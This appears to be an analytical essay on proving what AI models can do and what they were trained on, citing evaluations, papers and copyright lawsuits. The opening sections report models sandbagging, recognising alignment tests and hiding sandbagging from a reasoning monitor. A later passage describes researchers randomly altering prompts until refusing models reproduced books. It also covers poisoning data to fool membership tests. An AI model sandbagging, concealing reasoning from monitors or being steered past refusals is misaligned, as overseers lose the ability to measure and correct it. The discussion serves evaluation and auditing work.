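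Apollo ran tests of this kind on GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. The tests gave the model reason to think a high score might lead its developer to remove its knowledge or block its deployment. According to OpenAI's report on the model, GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two of the tests, and got 99.6% right in a third where it had an incentive to stay below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of these tests. But in 52% of the samples from the third test, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being tested for alignment, compared with none of the samples where it had no incentive to fail. In some samples, it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception.

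The high scores are evidence of ability, whatever the model suspected. They are weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 would not sandbag elsewhere, because a model that recognises a sandbagging test has a good reason to answer honestly. The 48% of samples with no clear signs of awareness in the written reasoning offer some reassurance. If every sample counts equally, accuracy in that group was above 99% even if it contained all the errors. But the model may have recognised the test in some of those samples without writing that down.

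Results since then have not settled this. Transformer reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol far less often mentioned being tested than GPT-5.5 did. Apollo, as quoted by Forkast, cautioned that the model might be less aware of tests, or that its awareness might only be less visible. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) says it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they could have learned to evade detection.

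GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, makes written reasoning still less reliable as evidence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes telling the model to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, which is low enough to mislead but far too high for a below-chance test to catch. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had sandbagged on. The same monitor caught nearly all of the questions GPT-5.6 Sol had sandbagged on. On coding tasks, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging.

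OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. These results show that Astra can hide sandbagging, but they don't show that it tends to. In these tests, it did not hide its reasoning when OpenAI only mentioned the monitor. Apollo also tested Astra, but had only three days, with access to the model's reasoning on two of them. It found signs of test awareness in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo did not consider the low rates of bad behaviour it saw to be substantial evidence either way.

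### Who should have to run the training

The most effective remedy so far requires fine-tuning, which outside parties and auditors often can't do. For example, the access that METR lists for GPT-5.6 Sol did not include fine-tuning. The blue team did badly in phase one of the auditing game even though it had the models' weights, which most auditors don't get.

This is a good reason to make developers run the training before they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They already have the model and the tests, and a single demonstration requires few resources. If a rule left the job to auditors without access, nobody would do it. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, including by sandbagging. A regulator could already read that as a duty to fine-tune wherever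 feasible.

Training a model on demonstrations won't always be feasible. Demonstrations from another model could disrupt a reasoning model's thinking, and open-ended research may have no correct answer to demonstrate. Developers can try reinforcement learning instead, but in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that kept abilities hidden throughout such training. A developer in this position can still report the model's scores, but should not claim to have ruled out sandbagging.

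An auditor also can't just trust the developer to fulfill this duty, because a developer that wanted a low score could train the model badly or stop early. She could reduce this risk without holding the weights by writing the demonstrations herself and keeping most of the test questions secret, while the developer ran the training on its own servers and gave her the transcripts. She could also ask for a control, a copy of the model with one ability locked behind a password, which the training should unlock. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest using locked models this way to check whether an elicitation method works.

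She would still have to trust that the developer trained the model it plans to release. Letting her fine-tune that model herself through a secure interface would be simpler, and Charnock and colleagues thought leading developers could already offer this. When a release depends on a claim, the developer should have to offer such access or explain why it can't.

### Answering a false accusation

A developer whose model sets off a false alarm can show that the warning has an innocent explanation, though it can't prove that the model never sandbags. If the score stays flat after training that did unlock a control model, the ability is probably absent. If the score rises, the developer can train comparable honest models in the same way and see whether they gain as much. A gain of 10 points would not stand out, given the results for Baobab and the honest small model, but a gain of 35 points would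 be much harder to explain.

The developer can also disclose facts the auditor could not have known. Yew's makers could have cleared the model in minutes by showing that its extra layers did nothing. The game's rules barred the blue team from trying to find out which model each audited model came from, but a real developer can open its records. If the evidence against a model is its own confession, the developer can point to the ordinary Llama models that confessed falsely.

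The simplest answer is often to accept the model's score after training as its ability and add the safeguards that ability requires, so that nobody has to decide whether the model was sandbagging.

If the accusation is that the developer trained the model to fail, the accuser should have to prove it. This is a claim about past misconduct, and a jump in the score after further training could also come from weak prompts or a training accident. But a large gain that no honest comparison model shows should be enough to shift the burden of production. The developer would then have to hand over its training records, though the accuser would still lose if the records didn't settle the matter.

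## Showing from outside what a model was trained on

A novelist who suspects a developer of using her book but can't see the training data can only look for evidence in how the model handles her text. Most research on this problem concerns membership inference, which is poor proof when an outsider uses it. Planted strings, watermarks and word-for-word extraction are better evidence, but an author has to add a string or watermark before the developer collects her text.

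### How membership inference works

Training improves a model's predictions of the text it trains on, so the tester starts by measuring how well the model predicts the novel. She runs a chapter through the model and records the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens, so a lower loss means better prediction. If the typical probability is 30%, the loss is about 1.2.

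Some prose is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. The tester therefore runs the same chapter through a reference model that probably did not train on the book. If that model's typical probability is 20%, its loss is about 1.6, and

score = reference model's loss − suspect model's loss = 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4.

She then compares the score with a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.3, the test flags the chapter as training data. Other versions use only the least predictable tokens, or adjust for how compressible the text is.

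The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Raising the cut-off for flagging a text lowers both. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, point out that one correctly identified image can be enough to prove unauthorised use. A copyright owner can therefore accept a low true positive rate if the false positive rate is very low.

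Suppose 500 of 1,000 books were in a model's training data, and a test flags only 10% of those, or 50 books. If the test's false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 5 of the other 500, so a flagged book has a 91% chance of having been in the data. If the rate is 9%, it flags 45 of the others, and the chance is 53%, barely more than the 50% before the test. An author whose book is flagged sees the same result in both cases, so she needs to know the false positive rate to judge how strong the evidence is.

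### Why an outsider can't measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a writer who tests whether a model was trained on her book cannot find out the test's false positive rate. They imagine a developer that collects the book with its other training data, flips a coin to decide whether to remove it, and then trains the model. The false positive rate is the chance that the test flags the book when the developer has removed it. To find that rate, the writer would have to show how the model would have scored her book if the developer had left it out.

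Measuring this directly would take many models trained without the book. By the 3/n rule from the capability tests, the test would have to flag none of about 300 such models to show a false positive rate of at most 1%. She doesn't have the rest of the training data or the training method, and even if she did, she couldn't afford to train one such model.

Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, most commonly texts written after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model can't have trained on. If the test flags 1% of them, its false positive rate appears to be 1%. But newer texts describe newer events, and the model may predict them badly for that reason alone.

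*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that an outside party can run because it needs only a model's text output. The test gives the model the first half of a passage, collects 50 continuations, and measures how much of the real second half they reproduce. The paper reports results as AUC, the chance that a text from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

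In a comparison of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after March 2024, the test's AUC was 0.84 for GPT-4 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. It fell to 0.57 and 0.55 in a comparison of old and new versions of the *same* articles, so much of the earlier success probably came from differences in date and subject. The second comparison may understate the test's accuracy, because a revised article can keep wording that the model trained on. But the AUC for GPT-4 varied from 0.57 to 0.84 depending on the comparison texts, so the test has no error rate that an author could rely on in court.

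Tests on image models have the same problem. In two set-ups from earlier research, Liang and You could separate most of the training images from the comparison images without using the model being tested. Many earlier experiments also trained a model on the same images hundreds of times, while a large model may be trained on each image only once. The tests did much worse after Liang and You removed these advantages.

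Another substitute is to compare texts from just before and just after the developer's stated cut-off date, which are likely to be similar in style and subject. This can help only with texts from those few weeks, and it may not help even with them. A developer with a cut-off in April 2023 could have last copied a newspaper's website in 2022, missing the articles published just before the cut-off. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its training data may include material from after its official date.

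An author could also compare how well the model predicts her published text and her unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes the rest of the internet. They imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia pages about Harry Potter. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that the developer trained it on the book.

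Membership inference does better on fine-tuning data. The coverage test by Hallinan and colleagues had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85 on Tülu, a family of open models. Here too, the comparison texts came from different datasets, which may have made the task easier.

### Planting a canary

A canary is a random, unique string that an author hides in a document so that she can later test a model for it. It solves the problem of having nothing to compare against, because she can create the comparison strings herself.

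Suppose a newspaper generates 1,000 random strings, picks one by lottery and hides it in the code of a web page. After a developer releases a new model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model did not train on the published string, nothing distinguishes that string from the other 999, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having the lowest loss. If it ranks first, p = 1/1000. In general, if the newspaper draws one string from N and treats a rank of k or better as proof, then

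false positive rate ≤ k/N.

This holds for any model, however the developer trained it, because the only randomness comes from the newspaper's lottery. Even a weak canary test can therefore be strong evidence. If a string in the training data ranks first only 10% of the time, it is still 100 times more likely to rank first than if the model had not been trained on it. If an author initially thought there was a 20% chance that the model was trained on the string, a first place raises that to 96%.

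The newspaper has to choose each canary at random and should be able to prove that it did. It could deposit the full list of candidate strings with a notary before publication, so that nobody can accuse it of inventing 999 unlikely strings afterwards. It also has to report every canary it planted. If it planted 100 and reported only the best, there would be about a 10% chance that at least one ranked first by luck.

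Planting many canaries helps, provided all the results are reported, because a model that saw a string once may barely remember it. Suppose the newspaper plants 20, ranks each against its own set of 999 comparison strings, and finds 6 in the top 100. Each of those ranks is weak evidence alone, but the chance of getting at least 6 by luck is only about 1%.

The string should also be meaningless and invisible to ordinary readers, so that nobody copies it. If it appears on other sites, the model may have learned it there. A dishonest owner could post it widely to frame a developer who had never collected the article.

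The main drawback of canaries is that an author who plants one today can't use it to test a model trained last year. The developer may also strip out hidden text before training, which removes the canary but leaves the article in the data. And ranking the strings by loss requires token probabilities, which many public interfaces don't provide.

### Watermarking the words

A watermark is a secret pattern spread through the wording of a text. The software that writes or rewrites the text uses a random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text uses green tokens slightly more often, and the text's owner can check the model's output for this.

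Zhang and colleagues give an example passage with 28 green tokens, where ordinary human writing would have about 9. The chance of this happening by accident is about 1 in 14 trillion. A model that had merely trained on such passages would favor green tokens less strongly, but its owner could collect much more output to test.

According to Zhang and colleagues, this kind of detection can work with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That could suit a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning a model on answers from the company's own chatbot. It is much less useful to a novelist, because her books would make up far less than 5% of a large model's training data and she would have to let software change her words before publication.

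### Getting the text back out

Extraction requires no preparation. The tester gives the model a short opening from a work and checks whether it continues the text word for word. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. The prompt "1 2 3 4" has one obvious continuation, so completing it proves nothing. But if each of the next 50 words of a news story could plausibly have been either of two words, there are about 10¹⁵ continuations. Even after a million prompts, the chance of a false match is about one in a billion. This calculation simplifies by treating all continuations as equally likely, but it explains why testers want long, unusual passages and short prompts.

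Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, checked the reasoning by testing 14 open models on 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta and others had used for training. They gave a model 50 tokens of a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the next 50 to find the chance that it would produce them exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this chance was at least 0.1%. For comparison, if every token had a probability of 90%, the chance would be 0.5%.

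They then checked for false alarms by testing Llama models on books published after the models' training data ended, including the 2025 novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages had a chance of even one in a quadrillion. The 0.1% threshold is a trillion times higher, which leaves a wide margin against false alarms.

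Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B reproduced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", with some help at the chapter breaks. Its output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

Open models make this easier, because anyone can read their token probabilities and they have no filters. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four commercial models from 2025 through their public APIs. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it exactly, and then kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers altered the instruction at random, for instance by swapping letters for digits, until the model complied. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These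 are their best results for the same Harry Potter book:

| Model | Share of the book | Longest passage | Altered prompts tried | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking of them. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the training data for all four models ended, and extraction failed at the first step with every model.

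GPT-4.1's reproduction of 4% of the book is about as good as Claude's 95.8% for proving training use, because no model would produce 821 words of a novel by luck. The share of the book matters more for other questions, such as whether the model can replace the original.

A failed extraction shows much less about what a model was trained on. Most of the other experiments by Ahmed and colleagues recovered 10% of the book or less. Meta trained Llama on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued it, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the book from any model. Results also depend on the length of the prompt. They could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Extraction works best for famous books, which tend to appear many times in the training data. The author of an obscure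 novel may have no usable evidence even if the developer trained on it.

### Completing text the model never saw

Developers can object that models sometimes complete text they never trained on. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a model and found 50-token sequences that it could complete when given the first 25 tokens (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

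This weakens extraction as proof less than it seems to, because most of the 40% either had near-duplicates that the deletion had missed or followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the model could still reproduce only about 1% of the sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on another model, found that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate.

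Twenty-five tokens is only about 19 words. A model that could guess each token with 90% probability would complete all 25 about 7% of the time. For a 100-word passage, the minimum that Ahmed and colleagues accepted, the chance would be about one in a million. Most passages in a novel are much harder to guess than the 90% rate implies.

The length of a reproduced passage doesn't show which source the model learned it from, though. Cooper and colleagues tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The few passages it could complete were quotations, including one from the King James Bible and one from a speech by Barack Obama. An author should therefore use passages that nobody else has quoted, and claim only that those passages were in the training data. If the model reproduces most of the book, it is hard to believe that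 the text came from scattered quotations.

For each of six chosen texts, Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning data that contained no long piece of the text but made a model complete it. Somebody else could therefore use such data to plant evidence against an honest developer. A developer could hardly use the result as an excuse, since whoever builds such data needs the original text.

### Hiding or planting the evidence

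To escape detection, a developer could paraphrase the books before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, imagine a trial in which the accused may do this and the judge can't see the training data. Their software writes three paraphrases of each passage and keeps the one that best preserves the meaning while sharing the fewest words with the original. They fine-tuned models on either the originals or the paraphrases, then ran nine membership tests with the original texts as evidence.

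The tests detected some signal in models trained on the originals. Their performance fell sharply for models trained on the paraphrases, though some signal survived in certain kinds of fine-tuning. Paraphrasing should also make word-for-word extraction harder, because the model never trains on the author's exact sentences. Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not enough on its own for a copyright audit.

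Poisoned training data can mislead a test even when the developer is honest. Developers collect much of their data from the web, where anyone can post text. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) designed texts that make a membership test give the wrong answer. For example, a disgruntled author could plant text that doesn't count as a copy of his novel but makes the model score as if it had trained on the novel.

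The attack used one planted text to hide each item that was in the training data, and ten to make an absent item look present. It lowered the AUC of a test with a reference model from 0.647 to 0.089. Guessing would score 0.5, so the poisoned test was usually wrong. The paper also proves that if an attacker can find effective poisons, a test that works better on clean data is easier to manipulate into giving wrong answers.

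Pooling many texts, which normally makes a statistical test more reliable, did not help. For a set of texts that were not in the data, one such test gave p = 0.952 before poisoning and below 0.001 after it. A court that relied on the second figure would confidently find against an innocent developer. Mangaokar and colleagues, like Ertan and colleagues, experimented only on fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how well either attack would work on a large model's main training data.

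### Who should search the data

The developer can avoid most of these problems by searching its own training data. Liu and colleagues call this straightforward once there is a fixed rule for when two texts count as the same. A rule that requires 50 identical tokens in a row will miss a copy with one token changed in every 40, while a rule that requires only a few will match stock phrases everywhere. The parties should therefore agree on the rule before the search, include near-duplicates, and have someone read the matches.

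A search of the training data can settle cases that no outside test can. It would find *Sandman Slim* in Llama's training data even though the model can barely reproduce any of the book. It can also clear a developer by showing that a suspicious passage came from a licensed article that quoted the book, or that a canary came from a page somebody had planted. But the developer has to search the original files, before any cleaning or paraphrasing, and its fine-tuning data. If it has deleted those files, a search of what remains can still prove that a book was used, but can't rule it out.

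This is a strong reason to make the developer do the searching. A search also costs the developer far less than expert evidence would cost the author, as in the earlier example. Once a developer has indexed its data for one author, it can search it for the next at little extra cost, whereas each author has to build her own case from scratch.

The author should give the developer the text and a reason to search its training data. A long unquoted passage from the model's output, or a canary that ranks near the top, is already good evidence of training use, and a developer that disputes it should have to search. A membership score is too easy to get wrong, or to fake, to decide a case by itself. It could still justify a search, because a mistaken search harms the developer far less than a mistaken verdict could.

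## Getting the developer's evidence through a court

A developer that won't search its training data voluntarily may have to do so once someone sues. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. If they disagree about a demand, the judge weighs how useful the evidence would be against the cost of producing it. A claimant may therefore have to explain why she needs records she has never seen.

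### The privatization of proof

Cen and colleagues examined 13 lawsuits and groups of lawsuits about AI and older automated systems. In many of them, a private company controlled the evidence and could demand that the claimant justify access to it, which the claimant could not do without that evidence. Cen and colleagues call this the privatization of proof.

The company usually has seven things that the claimant lacks: the model, the data, the documentation, records of how people use the system, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. Most debates about access concern the model and the data, but a newspaper that wins access to a huge set of training data still needs engineers, computers and search tools to find its articles there.

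Companies and public agencies resist access with much the same arguments from case to case.

| Argument | Example |
|---|---|
| A general description of the system is enough | A California court accepted this for DNA-matching software |
| Existing studies already show that the system works | A Wisconsin court relied on a New York study of a program that predicts reoffending, though nobody had validated it in Wisconsin |
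| People make the decisions, not the software | The insurer State Farm said its staff used their own discretion on each claim |
| The material is a trade secret | Meta withheld the mix of data behind Llama 2 "for competitive reasons" |
| Disclosure would invade users' privacy | OpenAI resisted handing over ChatGPT conversations |
| Producing it would be too difficult or expensive | A Michigan agency proposed printing records screen by screen, when opposing lawyers said a single database query would do |
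| Another kind of access would be as good | Workday, which sells hiring software, offered training data to a rejected applicant who wanted the results for real applicants |
| The records no longer exist | Canadian immigration officials deleted their spreadsheets every day |

Any of these arguments can be true, but the claimant usually can't check. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors' lawsuit over Llama, Meta's representative testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library. Logs of the downloads turned up in April 2025. The authors learned of an internal database recording Meta's approvals only because another document linked to it. The court allowed more discovery in November 2025, after Meta had won on fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Earlier disclosure might not have changed the result, because the missing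 records mostly concerned how Meta got the books, and the authors had lost for lack of evidence of market harm.

### Secret software in criminal trials

Courts faced a similar problem earlier with TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Defendants wanted its source code to check it for errors. Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

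The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference to whether courts ordered disclosure. Some states ask whether experts generally accept a method, while others also consider whether anyone can test it and how often it fails. State courts that used the second test refused disclosure in all three of their cases, even though that test might seem to favour it.

In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose TrueAllele's code. It cited published articles and patents, and a defence declaration that showed a good understanding of the program's method. The defence had to know enough about the program to explain its request, and the court then treated that knowledge as a reason to refuse.

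A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Pickett* (2021). The developer's founder had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies of the program, and all seven predated the version used in the case. Earlier rulings had relied on the same evidence, which the court compared to a house of cards. The developer had offered to let the defence inspect the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and with handwritten notes only, but wanted $1 million in automatic liability for a breach. The court found that these terms made a meaningful review impossible and ordered disclosure under a protective order, which limits who can use the material and how.

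The defence in *Pickett* justified access to a secret program with evidence that most defendants lack. An expert had already inspected the code of FST, a comparable program, and found that it left out some weakly informative parts of the DNA. The published method did not reveal this, and later work showed that the omission could make FST overstate the likelihood of guilt. The expert could inspect FST only because a federal court had ordered disclosure in an earlier case.

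Publishers and novelists would probably have less difficulty than TrueAllele's record suggests, because parties to a US civil suit generally have broader rights to the other side's documents than criminal defendants do. The technology also differs, since nobody can find a novel by reading a language model's weights the way an expert can find a mistake by reading ordinary code. For claims about training, the most useful equivalent of source code is the training data.

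### Searching OpenAI's training data

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. Its complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing *Times* articles. *OpenAI accuses New York Times of ‘not telling the full story’* (Metz, 2024) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in January 2024 that a "rare bug" could produce exact quotations. On its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the model to repeat text, which it says is not how people use ChatGPT.

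This objection is strong if the question is how often ordinary readers use ChatGPT as a substitute for the newspaper. It is much weaker if the question is whether the model contains an article. If the model reproduces a long article word for word, an elaborate prompt doesn't explain how the model came to contain it, unless the prompt supplied the text.

The publishers asked for OpenAI's training records in February 2024 to find out which articles the company had used. At a hearing that September, OpenAI's lawyers told the court that the company had no tools to search its training data efficiently. OpenAI proposed what the judge called "a very, very tightly controlled environment", known in the case as the sandbox, where the publishers could search the data themselves. It provided two virtual machines for this.

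In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results disappeared from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer use it to trace where their articles appeared. They blamed OpenAI's engineers. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had requested a change to the machine, that the publishers had mistakenly stored their searches on a temporary drive, and that they only had to rerun them. Whoever was at fault, the publishers had been keeping their evidence on a machine their opponent controlled. Regular backups held by a neutral party would have avoided the dispute.

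The publishers then argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its training data. They sent it nearly 500 million requests to admit facts about that data, and OpenAI called the requests unreasonable. The eventual compromise gave OpenAI more of the work. The publishers supply their web addresses and six-word sequences from their articles, and OpenAI looks for matches in its data. A search by address misses an article that another site has republished. A search for six-word sequences can find such a copy unless someone has paraphrased it thoroughly, but it can also match stock phrases.

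In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the publishers alleged that OpenAI could have done this from the beginning, because it had searched its training data for their work before the first of them sued (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say they learned this only in April 2026, when the court made OpenAI's witness testify again because he had been unprepared the first time. These are one side's allegations, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of his testimony. If the allegations are true, the publishers spent about a year and a half arguing over a difficulty that did not exist. OpenAI responded that it would keep defending its users' privacy and fair use, according to the Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*.

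### The chat logs

Training data can't show how often ChatGPT gives users a publisher's text, so the publishers also wanted records of users' conversations. They discovered in November 2024 that OpenAI had not been keeping these records for the case. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase (Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*). The parties agreed to end most of that duty in September.

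According to OpenAI, the *Times* first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The dispute then narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected that proposal, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. Conversations unrelated to news can still be relevant to fair use, because working out how common copying is requires counting them too.

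Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three protections for users that Wang relied on: the reduction from tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. In March 2026 she also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predated its filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The filter could have made copying look rare in the later logs.

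On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Both figures could be right, because the first is about ChatGPT's output and the second is about what OpenAI copied.

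OpenAI counts 24 reproductions in the sample, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 reproductions, though any one user would still rarely see one. The News Plaintiffs dispute the sample, alleging that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations and replaced millions of those they had selected. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that the full logs would have shown substantial copying.

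The publishers' evidence has had problems too. OpenAI says their lawyers failed to disclose that they had funded a key study, and that they withdrew it in October after the court granted OpenAI's motion. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November. The dispute over evidence has produced a lot of data, but after nearly three years the court has not decided whether the training was lawful.

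### When the claimant's prompts are evidence

A developer may also want to see how a claimant tested its model. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a group of authors included ChatGPT's summaries of their books in their complaint. OpenAI asked for all of their tests, including those that had produced nothing useful. A magistrate judge in California granted the request in June 2024. The district judge overturned this in August, because the lawyers' choice of prompts revealed their thinking about the case, which US law strongly protects. The authors had to disclose only the prompts, outputs and account settings behind the examples in their complaint.

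It is reasonable to let a claimant disclose only her successful prompts when she claims that a model contains a text. OpenAI can repeat those prompts, and a thousand failed ones would not make a long word-for-word match a coincidence. But if her claim is about how often copying happens, she should have to disclose all her attempts, since she could otherwise run 1,000 prompts and disclose only the three that worked.

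The question came up again in New York in March 2026, when OpenAI asked Wang for the prompts and outputs that the *Times* had used to create an exhibit in its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI also wanted to question the consultant who had worked on the exhibit.

In Germany, GEMA won against OpenAI in November 2025 without access to the model's internals. German courts have no equivalent of broad American discovery, so the Munich court had to infer memorisation from ChatGPT's outputs. This was easier than in many cases because OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. When it is unclear whether a book was in the training data, its author has to use the outputs to establish that too.

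TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that the Munich court also ordered disclosure, but only as part of the judgment. Once GEMA had shown that the model could reproduce the lyrics, OpenAI had to deal with the technical difficulty of removing them. According to Bird & Bird, the court recognised this difficulty but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. The lower court applied the same reasoning against Suno in July 2026, comparing the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which can hold a recognisable copy without preserving every detail. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this contradicts a UK ruling in a case brought by the picture agency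 Getty Images. Until higher courts decide, a court in Munich may accept outputs as proof of a copy inside the model even if a court in London does not.

### A three-part test for access

To break the circle, Cen and colleagues propose a test for judges to apply to requests for evidence. The judge first compares what each side has. The request fails if the claimant could already prove her case, because she doesn't need the access. It also fails if she couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has, because the access wouldn't help.

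The second part compares the request with the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of her claim. For a publisher with a few copied articles, this might be the ability to query all the relevant models and see whether they reproduce more. The test favours the request if

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access.

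The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access on her own. The risk is the developer's possible loss multiplied by its probability.

In the third part, the developer can offer an alternative. The judge should accept it if it is as useful for proving the claim and has at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. Confidentiality counts as a risk, but the developer can't use it as a veto. A developer that insists on secrecy could instead let the court draw an adverse inference, which is a conclusion against the developer for withholding the evidence.

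Suppose a publisher sues over articles that a model reproduced, and the developer says the model only predicted ordinary journalistic phrases.

| Access | Benefit to the publisher | Risk to the developer | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to all relevant models (the minimum) | $2 million | 1% chance of losing $20 million = $200,000 | 10 | Baseline |
| A search of the training data | $6 million | 2% chance of losing $20 million = $400,000 | 15 | Passes |
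| A full copy of the training data | $50 million | 10% chance of losing $100 million = $10 million | 5 | Fails |

The publisher can have the search but not the copy. The developer might then offer to run the search itself while the publisher's expert watches. If this cuts the chance of a leak to 0.5%, the risk falls to $100,000 and the ratio rises to 60, so the judge should accept. The judge should reject an offer to search only by web address. That would also be less risky, but it would be less useful because it would miss copies on other sites.

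### Can a judge measure benefit and risk?

The definition of benefit is the test's weakest part, because the cost of replacing something is a poor measure of its value as evidence. Suppose the publisher asks for the model's weights. Training an equivalent model would cost $1 billion, and disclosure carries a 1% chance of a $5 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $50 million. The ratio is 20, so the request passes, although the weights may not help the publisher at all. Cen and colleagues expect such requests to fail because the weights would add little to the case, but that isn't how they define benefit. They avoid measuring the chance of proving the claim because nobody can know it in advance. However, judges already have to estimate it roughly in ordinary discovery disputes, and even a rough estimate would be a better measure of benefit than a precise replacement cost.

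The ratio can also give odd results when the minimum access is very safe. If querying the models carried a risk of only $2,000, the baseline ratio would be 1,000. The search of the training data would then fail, even though its benefit and risk had not changed. The publisher could only query the models, which may not be enough to answer the developer's defence.

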